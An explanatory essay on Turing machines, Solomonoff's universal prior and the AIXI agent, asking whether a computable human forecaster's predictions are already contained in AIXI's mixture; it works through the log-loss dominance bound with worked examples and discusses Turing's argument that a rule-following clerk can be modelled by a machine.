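# Can humans be modelled as Turing machines, and are their predictions already contained in AIXI?

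## What are Turing machines, Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

If a person's reasoning is computable, some program could in principle reproduce every forecast they make. Can such a person ever predict better than AIXI, an idealised agent that combines the forecasts of every possible program?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of what a fully general learning agent would do with unlimited computing power, and nobody could build it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. It makes predictions using a theory that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which relies on Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of what a machine can calculate. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but grants that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm.

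### Turing machines and what they cannot compute

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of step-by-step calculation by fixed rules with unlimited memory. The memory is an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, such as 0 or 1. A head reads and writes one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a finite table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. Some entries make the machine halt. The input is what is on the tape at the start, and the output is what is on it when the machine halts.

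Nobody has found a definite procedure that a Turing machine cannot carry out, even though the machine looks feeble. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything people can calculate by following definite rules. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because "definite rules" is an informal notion.

Since the table is finite, one can write it as a string of 0s and 1s on another machine's tape. A universal machine is a Turing machine that takes any other machine's table and an input, and carries out the same steps that machine would. A laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is limited. Below, a "program" means a string that some fixed universal machine can run, and its length is the number of bits it contains.

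A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right value for every input. If the values are real numbers, such as probabilities, the machine must compute them to any requested precision. Most functions are not computable. Programs are finite strings, so they can all be listed in order of length, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to fit in any list, even an infinite one.

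The best-known uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program called Check could do this, always finishing and always answering correctly. Then one could write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program *p* and uses Check to decide whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. If Check answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Check answers "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. So when Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Check answers. Check is then wrong about Contrary, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so Check cannot exist.

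A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly says of any program whether it ever stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) cites a machine with only 25 states that tests the even numbers greater than 2 in order and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Asking the oracle whether this machine halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Oracles also give mathematicians a scale for degrees of uncomputability. A Turing machine with a halting oracle can decide whether any ordinary program stops, but the argument about Contrary applies unchanged to machines with the oracle. Deciding whether those machines stop takes a stronger oracle, and so on without end.

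The same limit shows up in a function that one can define in a sentence. The busy beaver function BB(*n*) is the longest run, in steps, of any halting Turing machine with *n* states, two symbols and a blank tape at the start. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 to have a simple example of an uncomputable function. (Radó also counted the marks left on the tape, and some writers use BB for that number; Blanchard and colleagues write S(*n*) for the number of steps to avoid the muddle.) The first values are

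- BB(1) = 1
- BB(2) = 6
- BB(3) = 21
- BB(4) = 107
- BB(5) = 47,176,870.

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine with that last running time in 1989. In 2024, an online collaboration finished proving that no five-state machine runs longer and then halts. The proof goes through 181,385,789 machines, and a computer has checked it line by line. For six states, we have only a lower bound, which is a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

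No program can compute BB, because such a program would let us solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. To find out whether an *n*-state machine halts, we would compute BB(*n*) and run the machine for that many steps. If it were still running, it would never halt. A computable upper bound on BB would work just as well, so none exists. In this sense, BB outgrows every computable function. Each value is still a whole number that people may manage to determine by proof, but no single method yields them all.

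### Predictors and log loss

A predictor is a rule that turns everything observed so far into probabilities for the next observation. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. This loses little generality, because weather records, prices and pictures can all be encoded as bits. A person who states a probability for each next bit is a predictor if they would state one after every possible history.

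Log loss scores a predictor with a penalty equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was zero.

Suppose a forecaster, Anna, gives rain a probability of 1/2 on the first of three days and 3/4 on each of the next two. It rains on the first two days and stays dry on the third.

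| Day | Anna's probability of rain | What happened | Probability she gave it | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | rain | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3/4 | rain | 3/4 | 0.415 bits |
| 3 | 3/4 | dry | 1/4 | 2 bits |

Anna's total loss is 3.415 bits. Someone who said 1/2 every day would have had a total loss of exactly 3 bits on the same sequence. The difference, 0.415 bits, is Anna's regret relative to that person. Her confidence reduced her loss a little on the second day but increased it by more on the third.

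The logarithms of several probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so we can also multiply the three numbers in the fourth column and take minus the logarithm once. The product is 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32, which again gives 3.415. Total log loss therefore depends only on the probability that the predictor assigns to the whole sequence. We can treat a predictor and a probability distribution over whole sequences as two notations for the same thing.

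### The universal prior M

Suppose we do not know whether to trust Anna or the person who always says 1/2. We can give each a weight of one half and average the probabilities that they assign to whole sequences. For rain, rain, dry, the average of 3/32 and 4/32 is 7/64. After each day, we multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. After these three days, Anna's weight is 3/7 and the other forecaster's is 4/7. Our forecast for the fourth day is the average of their forecasts, using these new weights. This is Bayes' rule, and it also works with more than two forecasters.

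Solomonoff's idea was to put in all of them. The universal prior M is a mixture of every predictor in a very wide class, with more weight on those that have shorter programs:

$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Here *x* is a finite sequence of observations, ν runs over the predictors in the class, ν(*x*) is the probability that ν assigns to *x*, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The weight 2^(−K(ν)) is the chance that fair coin tosses would spell out that program. A predictor with a 10-bit program therefore starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program starts with about a millionth. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these chances add up to at most one.

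An equivalent definition, suggested by the coin tosses, is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits produces output beginning with *x*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor but are not necessarily equal. Both depend on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching languages changes K(ν) by at most the length of a translator between them, a fixed number of bits that does not depend on ν.

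Ideally, the "very wide class" would contain all computable predictors and nothing else, but no program can list exactly those. To know that a piece of code is a proper predictor, one must know that it gives a forecast for every possible history, which means solving a halting problem for each history. Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, included the defective programs as well. The members of this larger class are called *lower semicomputable semimeasures*, and each half of the name describes one kind of defect.

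A value is "lower semicomputable" if a program can approach it from below. The program prints a series of estimates, say 0.2, then 0.31, then 0.3125, that never decrease, never exceed the true value, and converge to it, but it doesn't show how far each estimate is from the true value. M is lower semicomputable, and Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a way to approximate it in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. One runs all programs in parallel and, whenever a program has printed *x*, adds 2^(−ℓ) to a running total, where ℓ is the program's length. The total never decreases, but a program that has run for a very long time without printing *x* might still print it later, so nobody can tell when the total is nearly complete.

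"Semimeasure" means that the probabilities may sum to less than one. Some programs print a few bits and then fall into an endless loop, so the probability they contributed to those bits doesn't carry over to any longer sequence. The forecast for tomorrow might be 0.5 for rain and 0.3 for dry, with 0.2 on neither. One can read the missing 0.2 as the chance that the sequence ends, though Leike and Hutter regard it as mainly a technical trick. It doesn't harm prediction, because one can rescale the two numbers to sum to one. Rescaling never lowers the probability of any sequence, so it never raises the log loss.

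The class also includes every ordinary computable predictor. If a probability can be computed to any precision, it can also be approximated from below, and probabilities that sum to exactly one meet the requirement that they sum to "at most one".

### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

Solomonoff induction predicts by conditioning M on past observations. After a history *x*, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1) divided by M(*x*). This applies the same reweighting used for Anna and her rival to infinitely many forecasters at once.

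Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method works whenever a computable process generates the data. Let μ be the true probabilities of such a process, which may be a random one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\right]\;\le\;c\,K(\mu)$$

where *x*₍<t₎ is the history before step *t*, the symbol E stands for the average over the sequences that the process might produce, and *c* is a fixed number that is the same for every process. In words: at each step take the gap between M's probability and the true one, square it, and add up the squares forever. The expected total is finite and at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the process. An infinite series of squares can have a finite sum only if its terms shrink towards zero, so with probability one M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

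For a deterministic process, such as a program that prints the binary digits of π, the true probability of the correct next digit is always 1, and M's probability for it climbs towards 1. If the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads seven times in ten, past tosses can't reveal the next one. M's probability for heads settles at 0.7, which is the best forecast anyone could make from the earlier tosses alone. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, show that where a forecaster who knows the true process makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes E plus a surplus that grows no faster than the square root of E. Over a thousand tosses of the biased coin, the informed forecaster always guesses heads and errs about 300 times, and most of M's errors are those same unavoidable ones.

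Two limits of the theorem matter for a comparison with people. It applies to an average over what a *computable* process might produce, so it doesn't cover a world that no program describes. The bound also scales with K(μ), the length of the shortest description of the process. If that length is a million bits, the bound allows on the order of a million bad forecasts before the forecasts have to become good.

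### From prediction to action

M only watches. AIXI also acts, in cycles: it takes an action *a*, receives an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*, and takes the next action. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to some final cycle *m*. Hutter writes the whole agent in one line in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). In cycle *k* its action is

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

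It is easiest to read from the right.

The letter *q* stands for a program that might be running the world, and ℓ(*q*) for its length. The universal machine U runs *q* with the agent's actions as input. The last sum includes only programs that, given those actions, would print exactly the observations and rewards being considered. Those up to cycle *k* − 1 have already occurred, so any program that fails to reproduce them is excluded. Each remaining program has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), as in the coin-tossing definition of M, except that the programs now respond to the agent's actions.

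The square bracket is the reward still to come, from the present cycle to the last.

In front of the bracket, maximisation and summation alternate. The agent maximises over its actions, which it chooses, and averages over the observations and rewards, which it doesn't, weighting them by the programs that would produce them. The operations follow the order of time, because the agent will see the outcome of one cycle before it has to act in the next. A chess program that looks several moves ahead has the same structure, except that it uses the opponent's reply that is worst for the program, where AIXI uses an average. The "arg max" picks the first action of the best plan.

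A toy case with one cycle left shows the arithmetic. Suppose only two programs fit the past, of 10 and 12 bits, and the agent can go left or right. Under the shorter program left pays 0.5 and right pays nothing; under the longer one left pays nothing and right pays 1. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so left is worth 4/5 × 0.5 = 0.4 and right is worth 1/5 × 1 = 0.2. AIXI goes left. (The formula skips the step of rescaling the weights to sum to one, which would multiply every action's score by the same number.)

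In later work, Leike and Hutter replace the sum over programs with a mixture, ξ, that has the same form as M. It averages over all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, weights each by the length of its shortest program, and takes the agent's actions as given. AIXI is then any policy that maximises expected reward under ξ. This version makes it clearer that AIXI's predictions are the probabilities ξ assigns to the next observation and reward, since the agent itself outputs only actions. To compare AIXI's predictions with a person's, one has to compare these probabilities with the ones the person states.

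### How uncomputable are M and AIXI?

No program computes M, because another program could call it as a subroutine and always output the bit to which M assigned the lower probability. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is also incomputable, for every choice of universal machine. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could run the same program, give no reward as long as the agent followed it, and give full reward forever after the first deviation. An agent that follows the program in this environment never receives any reward, so the expected value of continuing to follow it approaches zero. But the environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture and never loses it, because it fits everything that has happened, so deviating always has at least a fixed positive value. Eventually the best action is to deviate,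 which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

Uncomputability comes in degrees, and M is near the low end. As described above, M(*x*) can be approximated from below. A forecast is slightly harder to approximate because it is the ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both numbers increase. Leike and Hutter show that forecasts from M are limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of estimates that converges to the right answer, but the estimates may go up and down along the way, and the program never indicates how close they are. Equivalently, a Turing machine with a halting oracle could compute M's forecasts to any precision.

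AIXI's level of computability depends on how close to optimal its actions must be. An agent whose expected reward is always within some small margin of the optimum can be limit computable, the same level as M's forecasts. Exact optimality is harder because when two actions have the same value, increasingly accurate estimates never establish that they are equal. The 2017 paper proves that exact AIXI is at most one level higher, where a machine with a halting oracle can approach the answer in the limit.

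AIXI's place in that extra level is less settled than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the paper's table of results lists only a weaker lower bound, which is that AIXI is at least as hard as the halting problem for a suitable choice of universal machine. The 2015 paper on AIXI does contain a result strong enough to rule out limit computability, but only for certain universal machines and an older definition of expected reward, which counts only futures that go on forever. In the 2009 paper, Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable, but that claim is safe only for the version that tolerates a small margin.

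## Why would a person's predictions already be inside AIXI?

In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. He wondered why people make any progress in philosophy, and contrasted them with an agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior over Turing machines. Such an agent, he wrote, could never realise that its prior was wrong. Commenters then discussed whether a person might also predict better than the agent. One argued that this was impossible because humans "are (can be represented by) turing machines" and AIXI incorporates all halting Turing machines, so it already incorporates anything that helps humans predict better than a "mere machine".

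This is close to a theorem, although it doesn't answer Dai's original complaint, which was about noticing a philosophical mistake rather than about forecasting. Dai had met the idea a year earlier, in a mailing-list thread he started, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). There he objected that Solomonoff's prior assumes a computable universe for no good reason. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't assume this, and that the prior is meant to beat any computable probability distribution over the universe. He added that if a person's reasoning is computable, even when it is about uncomputable things, it already appears "somewhere in Solomonoff induction". Dai agreed the next day that a computable human couldn't beat the prior in a prediction game, though he wondered about a person augmented with uncomputable physics. Two weeks later he thought he had found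 a counterexample, and the exchange that followed showed that the argument depends on a condition its short version omits.

### The premises

With its conditions filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human predictor H is computable. H is a particular person, with their memory and habits of thought, treated as a predictor. Some program takes any history of observations and works out, to any requested precision, the probability that this person would give to each possible next observation.
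2. AIXI sees what H sees. Both forecasters receive the same sequence of observations, and the person has no private source of news.
3. Success means low total log loss.

So on every sequence, AIXI's total loss exceeds the person's by at most K(H) bits, where K(H) is the length of the shortest program that computes H.

Premise 1 is slightly stronger than "a person is a Turing machine". A machine that imitated a person would turn sights and sounds into speech and movement, whereas a predictor turns histories into probabilities. A little extra code can convert the imitator into a predictor. After every history, the code gives the simulated person the question "how likely is each possible next observation?", reads off the answers, and rescales them if they sum to more than one. Dai accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion only for people whose probabilities come as numbers that an algorithm can produce,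 not as expressions like 1/BB(100).

Premise 2 plainly fails if the person has read tomorrow's newspaper. It also needs some care about what the person knew before the first observation. One can count all of H's memories as part of the program for H, which makes K(H) larger, or one can give M the same background before the game starts. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, take the second course. They let the universal machine consult a store of background data *q* while it runs its programs (one can think of *q* as a snapshot of the World Wide Web). They then prove that, on any sequence *x*, this better-informed version of M has a regret against a rival with program *p* of at most

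$$MI^{q}(p:x)+\text{constant}$$

The first term is the number of bits by which M's loss on *x* would fall if M were given the rival's program *p* as well as the background *q*. It measures the information about *x* that *p* adds to *q*. Up to a constant, it is never more than the number of bits needed to describe *p* given *q*, and it can be far smaller. Suppose a rival's program includes an endless list of coin tosses for making random choices. The program is infinitely long, but the tosses contain no information about the weather, so they don't help it forecast the weather better than M. Most of what a person remembers, such as old telephone numbers and song lyrics, would likewise lengthen the program for H without helping H predict better than M. Ebtekar and colleagues also show that clever programming can't create useful information: on average, the output of a program *r* bits long contains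 at most about *r* bits of information about *x* beyond what was in *q*.

Dai's counterexample revealed the need for premise 3. He proposed scoring predictors by how many guesses they get right. At each step, an opponent with a halting oracle works out which bit M assigns the higher probability and produces the other one, so M's best guess is always wrong. A trivial program that always guesses 0 is right infinitely often, because if 0 ever stopped appearing, the rest of the sequence would be all 1s, M would come to assign 1 the higher probability, and the opponent would have to produce a 0. The program's lead over M therefore grows without limit.

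Yudkowsky answered that the relevant proofs are about accumulated log probabilities, and that by that measure M loses only a finite amount to any computable predictor, in any environment. The opponent's sequence shows why both of them could be right. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 loses exactly *n* bits over *n* steps. M loses at least *n* bits, because it always gives the actual outcome a probability of at most 1/2. But the bound proved below limits M's extra loss to a fixed number of bits, however large *n* is. So although M is on the wrong side of 1/2 at every step, its probabilities must approach 1/2 quickly enough that the margins add up to a finite total.

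The claim that AIXI predicts at least as well as a person is about the probabilities each assigns. It doesn't necessarily hold for the number of correct answers, or for the betting games that Dai later constructed.

### What the mixture contains

AIXI uses *monotone* Turing machines, which read their input and write their output in one direction and can't change a bit once they have written it. Their output counts as it appears, whether or not the machine ever stops. The phrase "all halting Turing machines" is therefore wrong, since a program that produces an endless sequence of observations never halts, but the argument still holds after this correction.

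Perhaps the commenter meant programs that always produce a next forecast. That would be the class of computable predictors, which no program can list. A related difficulty is that no universal predictor can both be computable and keep up with every computable predictor. Sterkenburg traces this problem to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any computable predictor can suffer infinite regret against a program that runs it and confidently forecasts the opposite.

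Levin's larger class, which includes programs that may stop producing output, avoids this problem because it contains M, which dominates every member of the class. Not every class contains such a member. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* compares seven classes of predictors to determine, for each pair, whether one class contains a member that dominates everything in the other. These 49 questions reduce to four basic ones, and the answer is yes for only two of them.

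The argument requires only that H belong to the class. H does, because the class contains every computable predictor. The class also contains many defective programs that the commenter's phrase doesn't cover.

The word "incorporated" can also mislead. H is one term in an infinite weighted sum, not a copy of the person that AIXI consults on hard problems.

### The dominance proof

Take any finite sequence of observations *x*. M(*x*) is a sum with one term, 2^(−K(ν)) ν(*x*), for each predictor ν in the class, and one of those predictors is H. No term is negative, so deleting all the others can only make the total smaller:

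$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(H)}\,H(x)$$

This property is called dominance: M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that H gives it. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 H(x)+K(H)$$

The left side is M's total log loss on *x*, and the first term on the right is H's, so M's regret against H is at most K(H) bits.

The proof doesn't depend on where *x* came from. Solomonoff's convergence theorem is about an average over what a computable process might produce, but this result holds for each individual sequence. The sequence may come from a computable world, an uncomputable one, or an opponent who has studied M and chooses observations that M predicts badly. The length of the sequence doesn't matter either, since K(H) stays the same however many observations there are. If H ever gives zero probability to something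 that then happens, H's loss is infinite, while M's stays finite because M gives every finite sequence a nonzero probability.

AIXI uses the version of M that takes actions as given, and the same step works there. H gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything so far and the action just taken, and H is again one term in the sum. This compares two forecasters on the same run, with AIXI choosing the actions. It doesn't cover what would have happened if the person had chosen them.

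Other weights would not give a much better bound for people. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) finds that 2^(−K) is essentially as good as any set of weights that a short program can approximate from below, so switching to such a set could reduce the bound for H by at most a constant. The choice of universal machine also shifts the bound only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this constant is small for a machine chosen at random. K(H) therefore has no definite value until someone picks a machine. Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) starts from this familiar complaint.

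The bound also leaves a subtler gap, because it limits only the total regret since the beginning. Suppose a person forecasts much worse than M for 1,000 days, then has an insight that makes them brilliant. From that day on, they could outdo M by far more than K(H) bits without breaking the bound, because their earlier losses offset their later gains.

Most of this gap can be closed because M belongs to its own class. M therefore also dominates the predictor "forecast as M does for *n* days, then as H does", whose program consists of the code for H, the number *n* and a fixed amount of extra code. This predictor and M make identical forecasts for the first *n* days, so any regret must come afterwards. After day *n*, M's regret against H is therefore at most K(H) + K(*n*) bits plus a constant, where K(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *n*. For *n* = 1,000, K(*n*) adds something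 like 10 or 20 bits, so a late insight gives the person very little extra advantage over M.

### A person with a 20-bit program

Small numbers make the bound easier to see, though no person has a 20-bit program. Let K(H) = 20, so H starts with a weight of 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576. Suppose for simplicity that H always gives a probability of 0.9 to the bit that comes next, and that the mixture contains only one other predictor, which always gives a probability of 1/2 and has all the remaining weight.

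| Bits seen | H's loss | Loss of always saying 1/2 | Mixture's loss | Mixture's regret against H | H's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 10 | 10.00 | 8.48 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 3.04 | 20 | 19.83 | 16.79 | 11% |
| 30 | 4.56 | 30 | 24.53 | 19.97 | 98% |
| 100 | 15.20 | 100 | 35.20 | 20.00 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 152.00 | 1,000 | 172.00 | 20.00 | over 99.99% |

For the first 20 bits, the mixture predicts little better than chance. Each correct forecast multiplies H's weight by 0.9 and the other predictor's by 0.5, so H's weight grows by a factor of 1.8 relative to the other's. After 24 such gains, H outweighs the other predictor even if it started a million to one behind. From then on, the mixture forecasts almost exactly as H does. Its regret stops growing at 20 bits, an average of 0.02 bits per bit predicted over a sequence of 1,000.

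The bound limits M's total penalty but doesn't spread the 20 bits evenly across forecasts, so it gives little assurance about any particular forecast, even when the average penalty is small. If H gives an event a probability of 1/2 and M gives it one in two million, and the event happens, M incurs the entire 20-bit penalty on that one forecast.

M's predictions can also be slow to approach certainty. Suppose the sequence follows a rule that H knows, so H gives probability 1 to every correct bit. M's regret still can't exceed K(H), so the amounts by which its probabilities for the correct bits fall short of 1 must add up to a finite sum. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that M's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function, because M always gives a little weight to programs in which the pattern breaks at an easily described future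 moment.

### Does AIXI discard anyone who makes mistakes?

AIXI's formula sums only over programs that reproduce every past observation exactly, which has led to a natural complaint. A camera recording a street picks up noise that nobody could predict, so a sensible person ignores the noise and predicts the traffic. Because AIXI keeps only models that got every pixel right, it seems to reject this person's model after the first frame and keep only absurdly detailed ones.

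A person's predictions would already be inside AIXI because a program can contain a forecaster together with a list of corrections. Anna, for example, gave rain a probability of 1/2 on the first day and 3/4 on each of the next two, and the weather was rain, rain, dry. We can turn her into a deterministic program that reads coin tosses and prints weather. The program treats the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and divides the range from 0 to 1 in proportion to her forecasts.

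- On the first day, rain gets the numbers from 0 to 1/2, and dry gets the rest.
- On the second, rain gets the lower three quarters of the first day's rain interval, which is 0 to 3/8.
- On the third, dry gets the upper quarter of what remains, which is 9/32 to 12/32.

The last interval has a width of 3/32, which is the probability Anna gave to the whole sequence. Every number that begins 0.0101 in binary falls inside it, so Anna's program followed by the four bits 0101 prints rain, rain, dry without error. Those four bits are the corrections, and we get four by rounding up her log loss of 3.415 bits. In general, one might need an extra bit or so. Better forecasts would have needed fewer correction bits.

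AIXI's formula keeps the versions of Anna's program whose corrections match the past, whether or not Anna herself was right. Their total weight is 2^(−K) × 3/32, where K is the length of her program without corrections. This equals her weight in the mixture times the probability she gave to the past. Of the numbers from 9/32 to 12/32, the share that make her program print rain on the fourth day equals her probability of rain on that day, so together these deterministic programs behave like one probabilistic forecaster.

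Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give the general result. Leaving aside the empty sequence, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure there is a monotone machine that produces sequences with exactly those probabilities when fed with coin tosses, and every such machine defines a semimeasure of this kind. Any working program for the universal machine consists of a codeword *I*(*i*) that names machine *T*ᵢ, followed by the input for that machine. Grouping the programs by codeword gives

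$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

where ℓ is the length of the codeword and λ is the chance that machine *T*ᵢ prints something beginning with *x*. So the chance that random programs print *x* is a weighted mixture of predictors. Wood and colleagues prove the converse as well: every universal mixture is the random-program prior of some universal machine. Solomonoff had considered four methods of prediction in 1964 and conjectured that they were essentially equivalent, according to *Predictability and Randomness* (2024). The equality of Wood and colleagues is exact, but the weights in their formula are 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a codeword and need not equal K(ν). If one insists on weights of 2^(−K(ν)) and the same machine on both sides, the two forms agree only up to a constant factor, which changes the regret bound by a constant number of bits.

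Noise then stops being a problem, because random pixels need about the same number of correction bits under every model. The comparison depends on each model's length and the accuracy of its forecasts. A model that is 100 bits longer than another but needs a tenth of a bit less correction per observation overtakes it after 1,000 observations. An overfitted model that "predicts" old noise has to store that noise in its program, which takes at least as many bits as the corrections would have.

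### Possible worlds or methods of predicting?

One can think of each predictor in the mixture as a possible world, a program that generates everything the observer will ever see, or as a method, a rule for forecasting from what has already happened. The two are mathematically the same, because both assign probabilities to sequences.

The two readings still suggest different theorems. If the predictors are worlds, we want to know whether the true world is among them, and M's success seems to depend on the universe being computable. Dai raised this worry in 2009. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which does require a computable process, fits this reading.

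If the predictors are methods, we ask whether our own method is among them. The dominance proof fits this reading and assumes nothing about the world. Ebtekar and colleagues read the programs the same way when they call them "experts" and assume nothing about the data. But the guarantee is then only relative to the computable methods. If none of them can predict some part of the world, M may do as badly there as they do. A computable person has no lasting advantage over M even on a sequence that encodes uncomputable facts, though both may predict it poorly.

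A later LessWrong post concluded that Solomonoff induction needs only the original Church-Turing thesis, not the physical one, which is about what any physical process can compute. That seems right for forecasts that a person works out by rules, but too hasty for forecasts based on hunches. Someone who just feels that it will rain isn't following a rule they could write down, so to include their forecast in the mixture, we need premise 1 to hold for whatever goes on in their brain, though the world outside can still be uncomputable.

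### Predicting a person and predicting as that person does

One participant in the 2010 discussion objected that AIXI might be able to predict what a human would predict without agreeing with it. This is a fair point about one kind of program. A model of the world that contains Anna may assign a probability of 99% to her saying "rain, 75%", but only 10% to rain. If the mixture contained Anna only as part of such world models, her skill at predicting the weather would not improve AIXI's weather forecasts.

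But the mixture also contains a program, H, that forecasts rain as Anna does. To build H, we can take code that works out what Anna would say after any history and add an instruction to use her number as the program's own probability of rain. This makes the program a few bits longer. H then predicts the weather using Anna's way of thinking, whereas the original code only predicts what Anna would say.

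Its presence alone doesn't settle whether AIXI will agree with her, since M contains every foolish forecaster as well. What decides the matter is the weight that H has after the observations *x*, known as its posterior weight. By Bayes' rule this is

$$w_H(x)=\frac{2^{-K(H)}\,H(x)}{M(x)}=2^{\,R(x)-K(H)}$$

where R(*x*) is M's regret against H so far. The second equality just rewrites the two probabilities as log losses. M's next forecast is the average of all the predictors' forecasts, using these weights.

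By this formula, each bit that H gains on M doubles H's weight. While H's lead, R(*x*), is far below K(H), H's weight is tiny and M may disagree with H completely, but H hasn't yet predicted much better than M. As the lead approaches K(H) bits, H's weight approaches 1, and M's forecasts become practically the same as H's. A weight can't exceed 1, so R(*x*) can't exceed K(H), which proves the regret bound a second time. In the toy example, the mixture's regret after 20 bits was 16.79, and 2^(16.79 − 20) is about 0.11, which is the 11% in the table.

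AIXI could predict everything Anna says and still disagree with her, but only as long as this doesn't make its predictions much worse than hers. Each time she predicts better than M, the weight of her method rises, so she can't keep doing so while her method has little influence on M's predictions.

If AIXI receives Anna's forecast each morning before it observes the weather, it can learn to rely on her much more easily. Her forecast is then part of its observations, so a short program can use the number she states as its own forecast without modelling her brain. M's regret on the weather, measured against her announced forecasts, is then at most the length of that program plus a term for the announcements themselves, which M also has to predict.

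## Can a human reasoner be modelled as a Turing machine?

The dominance proof is a few lines of algebra, so most of the doubt about the inclusion argument falls on premise 1, that some program computes the human predictor H. The commenter of 2010 ran together being a Turing machine and being representable by one. The first is a much stronger property than the second, and the arguments that people give for either often support something else again. Three claims get mixed up:

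- A person who follows definite rules does nothing that a Turing machine can't do. This is the Church-Turing thesis.
- No physical process does anything that a Turing machine can't reproduce. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis, and it covers brains along with everything else.
- The mind works by computing, so that computations in the brain explain how people think. Philosophers call this computationalism.

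Premise 1 is weaker than computationalism, because it leaves open what goes on between a person's observations and the probabilities they state.

### The clerk with pencil and paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by rote. Businesses and governments employed thousands of them, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised picture of such a clerk. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Jack Copeland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the conditions a method must meet for the thesis to apply. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, reach its result in finitely many steps, and be something a person can carry out with only paper and pencil, using no insight or ingenuity.

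In section 9 of his paper, reprinted in part in Epstein and Carnielli's *Turing and Post on Computability* (1989), Turing argues that a machine can take over the clerk's work. He imagines the clerk writing in a child's arithmetic book ruled into squares, and supposes that a single long strip of squares would do just as well. The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them digit by digit. Between one look and the next, the clerk's attention can jump only a limited distance.

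Turing then applies the same reasoning to the clerk's "states of mind". If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them, so Turing needs to consider only finitely many. He also assumes that the clerk's current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the clerk's next action and next state of mind. Under these assumptions, a finite table can describe the clerk's behaviour, with one simple action for each combination of state and visible symbols. A Turing machine can follow that table, though it needs several small moves to reproduce one large move by the clerk.

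Turing offered a second version of the argument that does without states of mind, which a reader might think are much richer than the settings of a machine. In this version, the clerk may stop after any step and forget all about the work, provided they leave a note explaining how to continue. The note and the symbols on the strip then determine everything that follows. Copeland gives a more general reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that however remarkable a state of mind may be, it affects the work only by determining one action for each of the finitely many things the clerk might be looking at, and a table can record those actions.

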